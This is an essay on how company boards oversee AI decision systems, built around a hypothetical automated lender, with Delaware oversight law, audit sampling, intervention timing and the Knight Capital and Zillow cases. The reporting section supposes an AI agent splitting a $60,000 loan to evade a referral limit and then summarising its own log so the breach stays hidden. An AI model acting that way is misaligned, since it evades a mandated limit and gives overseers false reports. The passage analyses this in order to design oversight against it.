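Meson gives examples of legal failures from lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they must give specific reasons for refusing credit when they use AI models, regardless of who built the model. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with a student lender over AI models that allegedly disadvantaged applicants by race and immigration status. Neither matter concerned directors' liability, but a lender's board that heard about a similar problem in its own system and did nothing would be in a weak legal position.

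The board would be in a worse position if it kept the system running because the profit exceeded the likely fine. Robert Rhee, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in October 2026, treats a knowing violation of the law as a separate form of bad faith. The business judgment rule does not protect such a violation, however profitable it is.

### What AI changes

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Because that case is brought by a state against a company, it would not settle what directors owe their shareholders.

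Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, predicts how Delaware courts will approach such a claim in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the legal standard stays the same, so directors must still act in good faith but do not have to understand how a model works. He expects the evidence to change, with judges looking for signs that directors knew what role the system played, had someone validate it, reviewed its performance, and gave employees a way to report problems.

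Matera is mainly concerned with AI that companies use for monitoring, such as software that looks for fraud or sorts employees' complaints. If such software misses something, no red flag reaches the board, and directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they never received. Directors could use this as an excuse, so Matera argues that they must also respond to signs that the monitoring itself is failing. *Algorithmic Oversight*, a shorter version of his argument, includes as examples a decline in the model's performance, alert rates that stay stable without explanation, and a gap between what the software reports and what regulators or whistleblowers are finding.

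Suppose the lender's monitoring software reports every week that the impact ratio is above 0.8, while complaints from one group of applicants triple. The software has raised no alert, but its reports conflict with the complaints. If the directors see both and do nothing, a court could infer bad faith.

Matera's view fits the existing cases well, except for his account of *Stone*. He says liability in that case depended on a failure to respond to repeated violations, but the court found no liability. The case better shows how much a reasonable reporting system protects directors, even when the system fails. The second Boeing decision supports both this reading and Matera's prediction about evidence. Boeing's board had held the meetings and received the reports, and its directors won even though the door plug blew off.

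A competing complaint is that the doctrine is less significant than it looks. *Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025) examined all the Delaware oversight cases since 1996 and concluded that the supposed revolution is "more rhetoric than reality". Fear of liability has changed how boards work, but courts rarely impose it. A case against Meta nearly tested the doctrine. Shareholders sought at least $7 billion over the company's handling of user data obtained by Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, but the parties settled a day after the trial opened in July 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025), no shareholder had by then won a claim that a board had totally failed in its oversight.

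Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in April 2026. Cencora, a drug distributor, settled claims about suspicious opioid shipments for $111 million. So a claim that survives a motion to dismiss can be expensive even if shareholders would probably lose at trial. Shiman and Matera can both be right. Records of board oversight matter mostly because they help directors get a case dismissed early, and few cases get past that stage.

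This limits how much the duty can protect the lender's applicants. A board can build an excellent record of meetings, questions and reports about a system that still treats people badly. The duty gives directors a strong reason to monitor the system, but a weaker one to check whether their monitoring is effective.

### Relying on experts

Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees, board committees and outside experts. The directors must reasonably believe that an outside expert is competent in the matter, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. An external algorithm auditor could qualify as such an expert, in which case the lender's directors could rely on the auditor's finding about discrimination without redoing the statistical analysis themselves.

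The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive, who had not told them how he arrived at the price. The Delaware Supreme Court found no report that they could have relied on. Matera similarly distinguishes informed from blind reliance, and thinks boards need to check periodically whether their trust in an AI system or its supplier is still reasonable. An audit gives directors little support if they know that the developer has since replaced the audited model.

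Section 141(e) also refers to reports by people. Directors can probably rely more safely on a summary written by software if a named officer has checked it and takes responsibility for it, or if it counts as a company record.

Directors can delegate a great deal of work, but they must still oversee it. They can let software decide loan applications, let a manager supervise the software and let a committee supervise the manager. After *Marchand*, however, they cannot let managers decide whether to tell the board about a mission-critical risk. Statutes also reserve some decisions for the full board, such as recommending a merger to shareholders.

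### Britain and South Africa

British law sets a stricter standard on paper. Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, so a careless director can breach the duty even when acting in good faith. The Act also prevents companies from excusing directors' negligence in advance, which Delaware charters do. After a single trader's hidden losses destroyed the London bank Barings in 1995, a court disqualified several executives from serving as directors because they had failed to supervise him. The judge held that directors may delegate tasks but must still supervise how others carry them out. A court might well apply this to a lending system that nobody was watching.

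In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite the British duty and Australian law in arguing that employees' use of AI agents without company approval is now so common that directors ought to know about it. They say that harm from an unapproved agent is therefore foreseeable. This argument would be difficult to make in a Delaware oversight case, where shareholders have to show what directors actually knew or consciously avoided.

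British directors must also promote the success of the company for its shareholders while having regard to employees, customers and others. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four models of this kind of duty, ranging from those that put shareholders first to those that give other groups more weight. It examines how far each model lets a board consider employees when AI could replace them. The paper finds the duty flexible enough to cover AI but notes that it is rarely enforced and that employees have very few ways to enforce it. The lender's borrowers would be in a similar position. A British board should consider them when setting the default limit, but they could not sue the directors for failing to.

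South Africa's King V Code, a set of governance principles, calls for human oversight of AI and a way to override it (Davison, 2026, *AI in the boardroom*). Directors who adopt an AI model's output as their own decision may lose the protection of South Africa's business judgment rule. Davison cites a University of Fort Hare article which argues that directors can delegate their duties only to a human being or a legal entity such as a company, and that AI is neither. The article suggests having a human expert validate the model's output before directors weigh it.

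That advice concerns decisions that belong to directors. It does not mean that a person must approve every loan.

### Can software be a director?

In Delaware, Section 141(b) requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. Germany has the same rule for the management boards of its stock corporations, while Britain requires at least one human director. One reason for such rules is that a bot "cannot be held personally responsible in law", as Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall. It has no money to pay damages and would lose nothing if disqualified.

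Delaware's statute may leave a way around the requirement that directors be human. Section 141(a) lets a company's charter give the board's powers to another "person or persons", and doesn't say they must be "natural" persons. Software is not a legal person, but a limited liability company is. A charter could in theory give the board's powers to one whose own rules require it to follow an AI system's instructions. This is speculative, and the people involved might still be liable. Section 141(a) transfers the board's duties along with its powers, and Delaware courts have held that people who control a company through another entity can owe duties of their own.

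The Cayman Islands, where many investment funds are legally based, generally let one company serve as a director of another. This makes it easier to give software a role on a board indirectly, through a company, but software still cannot be a director itself because it has no legal personality there either.

Most of the "AI board members" that companies have announced were not full directors. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said that a program called Vital had joined its board with a vote on investments in life-science companies. Hong Kong law did not recognise Vital as a director, and the firm's managing partner later described it as an observer. An observer can attend meetings and comment, but does not have a director's vote or duties. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, avoided this problem in 2024 by appointing its system, Aiden Insight,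 as an observer.

Kazakhstan has gone furthest toward a non-human director. In October 2025 its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented an AI system called SKAI as a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights (Samruk-Kazyna, *First in the Region*, 2025). SKAI analyses regulations and the board's own decisions since 2008. The board also includes the prime minister, who chairs it, the fund's chief executive and four independent directors.

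The regulator's view that the appointment is unlawful does not by itself undo the decisions SKAI voted on. Mondaq's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors* explains that two kinds of people can challenge a board decision in a Kazakh court: a director who was absent or voted against it, and a shareholder whose rights or interests it harms. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI, so a challenge would probably have to come from one of the human directors.

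## What must a board be told to know whether the system keeps to its mandate?

The lender's directors learn about its AI system mainly from reports. The 900,000 decisions made between two board meetings are logged, staff reduce the log to a few measures, and those measures fill a page or two of a committee's papers. At every stage somebody chooses what to pass on. Under the duty of oversight, the design of this reporting system is mostly up to the directors.

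### From the inventory to the committee

The chain starts with an inventory, a list of the AI decision systems the company uses. Keeping one is common practice among banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The lender's entry would name the system's owner, its current version, the decisions it makes and its mandate. A system missing from the list generates no reports. It may be missing because an employee started using an agent without approval or because a manager thought a tool too simple to count. The Federal Reserve's definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A lender that copied this definition could list the model that predicts defaults but omit the rule that refuses applicants based on those predictions.

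The log should record what information the system had about each applicant, which version decided, the decision, the reason, and any later change by an employee. In their 2011 guidance on models, US bank regulators told banks to analyse these changes, known as overrides. They wrote that a high rate of overrides is often a sign that the model needs revision (copy published by the FDIC, 2024). A log that stores only the final decision does not show overrides. Even a complete log cannot show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

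An AI agent may also write part of its own log. If it splits a $60,000 request into two $30,000 loans, the log shows two loans that needed no referral. To find the breach, someone has to see the applicant's original request, so the lender should store requests where the agent cannot edit them.

Staff then calculate measures for each term of the mandate.

| Term | What directors could receive | What the figures can hide |
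|---|---|---|
| Risk-adjusted return | Profit against forecast, and the range of possible losses | Profit from loans that harm borrowers |
| Defaults at or below 4% | Forecast and actual defaults for loans of the same age | Bad recent loans that have not had time to default |
| Impact ratio at or above 0.8 | The ratio for each group, by month and type of loan | Worse prices or smaller loans for one group |
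| Referral above $50,000 | Original requests above $50,000, compared with referrals | Requests that the lender never stored |
| Stop rule | Each suspension or near miss, and who restarted lending | Changes in how staff calculate the results |

Defaults are a particular problem because they arrive late. If the board meets every 90 days, the defaults it sees will mostly be on older loans, which an earlier version of the model may have approved. The 2011 guidance recommended "early warning" measures for models with long forecast horizons. The lender could use the share of borrowers who miss their first payment as one such measure. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the guidance now in force no longer discusses these measures in detail.

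Thresholds determine which of these figures get attention. The lender might alert the committee when defaults reach 3.6% or the impact ratio falls to 0.85, before either breaches its limit. But a manager who can change these thresholds can decide what directors hear about, so any change should require the committee's approval.

Incident reports cover events that the measures miss, such as a complaint that the system treated two similar applicants differently. Someone must first classify the event as an incident, and that person may work for the manager whose system failed. Boeing's employees complained about safety to managers, but the complaints went no higher. The lender can reduce that person's discretion by listing incidents that staff must report to the committee within a day, including any suspected unlawful refusal.

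Internal auditors check whether the earlier steps work. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, they generally assess whether a bank's controls on its models are rigorous and effective, rather than repeat the validation, which tests whether a model performs as expected. A clean internal audit is therefore good evidence about the lender's procedures but only indirect evidence about its loans.

Management condenses all this for a board committee, whose chair condenses it again for the full board. *Super Intelligence* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gives bank examiners a framework for evaluating AI. The OCC calls AI "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), internal reports under this framework may include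 important uses of AI and who is accountable for them, significant changes, exceptions to controls, incidents, compensation to customers and the results of testing. Exceptions are probably the easiest item to lose. Management can save space by reporting "three exceptions, all resolved" instead of describing what happened, but a director can do little with that summary.

### What a sample can miss

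Internal auditors cannot read 900,000 files, so they take a sample. Suppose 1 decision in 1,000 breaches the mandate, which means 10 breaches a day and about 900 between board meetings. If the auditors pick 300 decisions at random, each has a 0.999 chance of being clean, so

*probability of finding at least one breach = 1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%*

About three times in four, they would find nothing. For a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, they need a sample of *n* decisions such that 0.999^*n* is no more than 0.05:

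*n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995*

Reviewing a sample of about 3,000 files at ten minutes each would take about 500 hours, or roughly all of one auditor's working time between two board meetings. The sample size depends on how rare the breaches are and hardly at all on the number of decisions, so a lender ten times as large would need about the same sample.

A report that auditors "reviewed 300 files and found no breaches" is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. If 1% of decisions were breaches, a sample of 300 would contain at least one about 95% of the time, so a clean sample suggests that the true rate is below about 1%. But a 1% rate would still mean 9,000 breaches between the lender's board meetings. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every breach they read. If they notice only half, they need about 600 files for the same assurance.

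Auditors can find breaches by checking fewer files when they know where to look. If all 10 of a day's breaches occur among 200 applications from one website, 1 in 20 of those applications is a breach, and 59 of them picked at random are enough for a 95% chance of finding a breach. Once auditors understand a type of breach, a programmer can search every record for it, as long as the log contains the necessary information. Random samples are still useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to search for.

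Average figures would not reveal these breaches either. Suppose 3.5% of the lender's 6,000 daily loans normally default, and the system's breaches add 10 defaults a day. The default rate rises to about 3.7%, still within the 4% limit. If the breaches were wrongful refusals, the default rate would not show them at all.

Averages over time have the same weakness. An impact ratio of 0.9 for two months and 0.65 for the third averages about 0.82, if the numbers of applicants and the highest group's approval rate stay the same. The lender would report that it had met the 0.8 limit despite falling far below it in one month. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

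### When AI prepares the report

A company that automates its decisions may also automate the reports about them. If the lender's agent summarises its own log, it will count the $60,000 request as two small loans and report no missed referrals. A second AI system may make the same mistake if it reads the same log, especially if both run on the same model. The lender can reduce this risk by using separate software to calculate the measures from payment records and the applicants' original requests.

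The 2011 guidance called for banks to check that reports based on a model's output were accurate, complete and informative. One way to do this at the lender would be to add 20 fictitious breaches to a test copy of the log and produce the committee's report from it. If only 12 appear in the report, the reporting process has lost 40% of them, and the auditors can trace where they were lost.

Directors may use AI to summarize board papers again, a use PwC suggests. PwC found in 2026 that 40% of directors use AI in their oversight role, up from 35% a year earlier. In its annual survey, 35% of directors listed overreliance on AI outputs among their main AI concerns. The OCC, a regulator, also prepared its framework with AI's help, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text. That may be enough for a policy document, but a person who approves a well-written report on the lender's system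 has not checked its figures unless they compare them with the records.

### Effective challenge

Good reports also require someone who can object to them. Bank regulators call this effective challenge, meaning critical review by people who can find a model's faults and get them fixed. In its 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve said that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

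The lender's head of lending earns a larger bonus if the lender uses the model with the lower default forecast. An analyst may know that the other model is more accurate but be unable to insist on it, while a senior executive who could insist has the same bonus and therefore a reason to stay quiet. Effective challenge would need someone like a chief risk officer who understands both models, can block the choice, and is paid the same however many loans the lender makes. The committee should hear about the objections management overruled as well as those it accepted, because it can't learn of a dispute from a report that contains only the agreed answer.

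On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance. Effective challenge now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. The new text still mentions conflicting incentives, but Orrick point out that it drops the detailed treatment of separate reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers. The agencies now consider the rigour of a review more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation. They have a point, since a separate department can do poor work. But an outside director can easily find out whom a reviewer reports to, while judging whether a review was rigorous is much harder.

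The change matters even more for boards, because the 2026 guidance has no passage on directors' duties. Under the FDIC's copy of the old guidance, senior managers were to report regularly to the board on compliance with the bank's policies and on significant model risk, both for individual models and overall. Directors were to make sure the risk stayed within their tolerance and to order changes where necessary. The board or its delegates were also to review the policies every year.

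It is also not enforceable, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative and agentic AI. If the lender were a large bank, its scoring model would be covered but an agent that decided loans would not. The OCC's framework of November 2026 addresses agents and credit decisions but sets no requirements for banks. It says that boards and senior managers "may" receive information on important uses of AI.

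*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have published questions and documents that their examiners may use. An examiner's questions could prompt a bank's board to ask for better information. But the withdrawn 2011 text is still the more useful model for directors deciding what to ask for, because it describes what managers should tell them.

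### What boards report doing

The best recent counts of board practice come from company filings and surveys of directors. The accounting firm EY (2026) reviewed the filings of S&P 500 companies. Morrison (2025), in *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends*, summarised an earlier EY review of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. The nearest figure for how often boards discuss AI comes from Protiviti's global survey, *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026).

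| Practice | Result | Sample and date |
|---|---|---|
| At least one board committee oversees AI | 40%, up from 11% in 2024 | 80 Fortune 100 companies, filings to 31 July 2025 (Morrison) |
| The audit committee oversees AI | 21% | Same filings |
| At least one director has AI experience | 37%, up from 11% in 2022 | S&P 500 companies, 2026 filings (EY) |
| Share of all directors with AI experience | 5%, up from 1% in 2022 | Same filings |
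| The board discusses AI at every meeting | 26% | 772 respondents, published March 2026 (Protiviti) |

The first four rows count what companies disclosed. EY cautioned in an earlier review that a company may follow a practice without disclosing it. Some of the jump from 11% to 40% could come from companies describing work they already did, particularly as investors were asking about it. Disclosure is also weak evidence of the quality of oversight. A filing that assigns AI to a committee does not show whether its members ever saw an error rate. *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports directors' AI experience ranging from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics.

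Protiviti's figure has a different limit, because a board that discusses AI at every meeting may talk only about investment. None of these counts measures how many boards receive regular reports on whether a system keeps to its mandate. Other surveys suggest the information boards receive is often poor. *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge* (Hodge, 2026) reports PwC's finding that boards do not rate the information behind their companies' AI strategies highly. In Corporate Board Member's *2026 WDT Report* (2026), 53% of directors said they do not often receive real-time data between meetings.

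### Which directors should receive the reports

Most companies that assign technology to a committee give it to an existing one, usually the audit committee, which already receives internal audit's findings and meets more often than the full board. Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026) warns that an audit committee's focus on risk may lead it to neglect the strategic side of AI. This is a reasonable objection to giving the committee all of a company's AI policy, but a weak objection to sending it the lender's reports, since checking compliance with a mandate is the kind of work an audit committee does.

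Workload is a more serious problem. Three-quarters of S&P 500 companies already name the audit committee as responsible for cybersecurity. A survey by Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, found that audit committees were overseeing AI more while their members' readiness was still developing (reported in Cohn, 2026, *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI*).

A technology committee would have more time for AI. *Questions for Boards on Emerging Technologies* (2026) cites EY's finding that 17% of S&P 500 boards have one, up from 10% in 2018. But forming a committee does not add expertise to the board. If 5% of directors have AI experience, there is about one such director for every two boards of average size (10.7 members). A technology committee that recommended buying a system may also be slow to conclude that it is failing. Some companies assign AI to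 another existing committee, as Meta did with its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026). The leading AI developers have less choice, because an accord with the White House requires a committee.

For the lender, the audit committee is the better choice as long as it has time to examine the measures and can hire its own technical adviser. The full board should still approve the mandate and any change to its limits, because those are decisions about how much harm to accept. It should also hear directly about every breach of those limits, since automated lending is central to the business. A separate technology committee would make more sense if the lender began running dozens of AI decision systems and the audit committee could no longer review all the reports.

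## When can human directors effectively intervene?

Hearing about a breach helps the lender's applicants only if somebody can still act on it. People intervene effectively when they change what an AI decision system does soon enough to prevent or limit harm. They can reverse a single decision, suspend the system, change its mandate, or retire it permanently.

| Intervention | Example at the lender | Who should do it | How soon |
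|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a decision | Approve an applicant whom the system wrongly refused | Trained loan staff | Days |
| Suspend the system | Send applications to people, or return to an earlier model | The stop rule, or an employee on duty | Minutes to hours |
| Change the mandate | Lower the default limit from 4% to 3% | The full board | Weeks |
| Retire the system | Give up automated lending decisions | The full board | Months |

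Directors should leave individual decisions to staff. The system refuses about 4,000 applications a day, and if 1% of those applicants appealed, 3,600 appeals would accumulate in the 90 days between board meetings. The board should decide whether to change the mandate or retire the system.

It is harder to decide who should be able to suspend an AI lending system, because suspension can cost enough to deserve the board's attention but often can't wait for a meeting. The board can address this by approving a stop rule in advance, naming employees who may suspend lending without asking anyone, and keeping for itself the decision to restart after a serious breach. It also has to protect those employees if they raise a false alarm. They may otherwise hesitate to suspend lending, since everyone can see the money a false alarm costs but may never notice that an employee let a fault continue.

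### What a delay costs

Suppose a fault affects 2% of the lender's decisions and costs $40 each time.

*cost = decisions per day × share affected × cost of each × days until someone stops the fault*

The daily cost is 10,000 × 0.02 × $40, or $8,000.

| Who catches the fault | Longest delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic check every hour | 1 hour | about $333 |
| Staff who review daily figures | 1 day | $8,000 |
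| Staff who review weekly figures | 7 days | $56,000 |
| An audit committee that meets eight times a year | about 45 days | $360,000 |
| The full board | 90 days | $720,000 |

These costs are for a fault that begins just after a check. If a fault begins at a random time, then on average the next board meeting is 45 days away and the fault costs $360,000 by then.

The delay includes the time to notice the fault, decide what to do and change the software. Directors can speed up the decision, since Delaware law lets a board act without a meeting if every director consents in writing. But someone has to alert them first, and if the fault shows up only in defaults, months may pass before anyone has a reason to alert them.

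Suspension also costs money. If the lender earns more than $1.33 on each of its 6,000 daily loans and the applicants go elsewhere, halting all lending for a day costs more than the fault does. Sending only the 200 affected applications a day to human reviewers would be better, if staff can identify them. This comparison doesn't apply to a fault that breaks the law, such as refusing people because of their race. A stop rule will also sometimes halt lending when there is no fault. If chance alone triggers the rule on 1% of days, this would happen about once between board meetings.

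### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software fault nearly destroyed Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fault was in its order router, which split customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges. The router followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but it posed the same timing problem as AI. The main account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

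The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written code to take part. The new code reused a flag, a kind of on-off switch, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

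When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. The next day, Popper (2012) reported the company's first estimate of $440 million, or about $10 million a minute.

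From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that identified an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's $2 million limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders. If Knight's unwanted positions of $6.65 billion grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

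Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's directors had an opportunity to intervene months earlier, though no board could have done so that morning. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but, according to the SEC, did not consider more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from any of its systems. Directors who heard about the loss could have asked what would stop the next one, and they would have had nearly ten months to get an answer.

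They lost much of their control of the company instead. The Times Colonist's *Knight given lifeline after stock glitch* reports that a group of investors put in $400 million in return for stock convertible into 73% of the company, and that Knight agreed to add three directors to its board. Knight also lost customers. *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (Gandel, 2012) reports that trading on Knight Match, one of its systems, fell 44% in August. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the regulator's charges (SEC, 2013).

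### Zillow Offers: several months

Zillow, an American property website, got into trouble slowly enough for its leaders to act. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought homes, renovated them and resold them. The business depended on forecasting prices, sometimes six months or more ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

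Investors later sued, and *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a court order, recounts their allegations. Zillow had set its offers using an algorithm and the advice of pricing analysts. It aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month but fell behind its competitors, so it launched "Project Ketchup". Managers then raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. The investors still have to prove these allegations. An appeals court agreed that they could sue as a group, and in August 2026 Zillow (2026) was asking the Supreme Court to review that ruling.

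In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). In October it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year and blamed a backlog of renovations (National Mortgage Professional, *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, 2021). About two weeks later, on 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Rich Barton, the chief executive, explained that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

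Closing the business was an effective intervention because it stopped the losses from growing with each new purchase, but it came late. Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million that quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next. Together these losses exceeded Knight's. Zillow could absorb them because it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments and a profitable advertising business.

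Retiring a system does not reverse its past decisions. Zillow still had about 7,000 homes to sell and had to complete the purchases it had agreed to. The lender would also keep every bad loan its model had approved. A stop rule that paused buying in any city where sale prices fell a set amount below forecast might have limited the damage months earlier. If the investors are right that managers overrode the algorithm under Project Ketchup to buy more homes, Zillow also needed a limit on the managers.

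### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, combine work from philosophy, psychology, law and computer science. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
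- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do and when;
- self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due.

Sterz and colleagues' definition concerns individuals, so it needs some adapting for a board. The lender's directors have full legal authority over the lending system but may still lack causal power. If a supplier runs the model and no employee can disconnect it, a vote to suspend lending is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that doesn't work. Directors can check whether they have causal power by ordering a drill, in which staff suspend lending at a quiet hour and time how long it takes.

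Directors' epistemic access depends mostly on the reports they receive. Knight's senior staff had only partial access, because they saw the position growing but did not know what was causing it or how to stop it. A report of a breach should therefore list the actions the lender's directors could take and what each would cost.

A person can lose self-control when they are exhausted or so bored that their attention drifts. A board's members must also act together, so a board lacks self-control in this sense if its directors cannot assemble quickly, or if they have never overruled the chief executive and would not know how.

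Sterz and colleagues illustrate conflicting intentions with a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfairness, and who may neglect the second job for the first. A director who championed the lending system, or who owns shares that would fall if it stopped, has a similar conflict. Motivation also matters below board level. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, suggests that making oversight work satisfying could encourage the right intentions.

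To intervene effectively, directors also need enough time to learn of a fault, decide what to do and get the software changed before the harm becomes unacceptable. Sterz and colleagues say time pressure weakens the other conditions, but for a board that meets every 90 days, time alone often determines whether it can intervene effectively.

The other practical condition is a workable fallback for when the system is off. If people had to decide all 10,000 of the lender's daily applications at ten minutes each, they would need about 1,667 hours a day, or about 208 employees working eight-hour days. A lender that has dismissed its loan officers would not have enough staff, so its directors would have to choose between a faulty system and no lending, and would be tempted to leave the system on. An earlier model or a simple approval rule could fill the gap while a small team handled urgent cases.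 Staff have to test the fallback beforehand, because going back to older code can make a failure worse, as it did at Knight.

### Can people catch a machine's mistakes?

The lender could instead ask a loan officer to approve each of the system's decisions. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing other information. Sterz and colleagues explain that this bias is hard to avoid because people reasonably turn their attention to other work when a system is nearly always right. Nothing bad happens for a while, so they check even less, a pattern psychologists call "learned carelessness". People also make the opposite mistake and overrule a machine that was right.

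Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which participants saw an AI's prediction for each item they judged, and some also saw how accurate the AI was on items of that type. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, so they would have done better to accept every prediction. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

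The same pattern appears in their meta-analysis, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured each result roughly as

*g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation*

so a *g* of −0.5 means that people with AI scored half a standard deviation worse. In October 2026 the same researchers published a second analysis, covering 420 papers on generative AI.

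| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 analysis, people did better on average with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the loan officer would.

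The 2026 results come from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone. AI agents searched for and read the papers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 at each stage. The 2026 analysis leaves out simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are a better guide to the lender's scoring model and the 2026 figures to an AI agent.

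The newer work revises the advice on how to combine people and AI. In the 2024 work, explanations from the AI made no significant difference. In the 2026 work, people gained more from AI that explained its output, and combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect.

If the lender's model predicts defaults better than its loan officers do, requiring an officer to approve every decision will probably make the decisions less accurate. It makes more sense to send officers only the kinds of application that they judge better than the model does. The lender's mandate is based on the assumption that loans above $50,000 are one such kind, and the lender could check this by comparing the officers' results on those loans with the model's.

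Average accuracy is an incomplete test of oversight. A reviewer who makes ordinary decisions slightly worse could still be worth having if they caught a rare disaster. Experiments like these can hardly measure that benefit, because a fault that occurs once in 1,000 decisions would seldom come up. Some studies in the 2024 analysis tested people on as few as 15 images, and others on as many as 500.

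*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that the great majority of studies suggest people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. It concludes that policies assuming reliable oversight therefore create a false sense of security and make it easier for suppliers and policymakers to avoid answering for the harm. Sterz and colleagues find the evidence more mixed. They cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, and research suggesting that people get better at this when their training includes deliberate errors.

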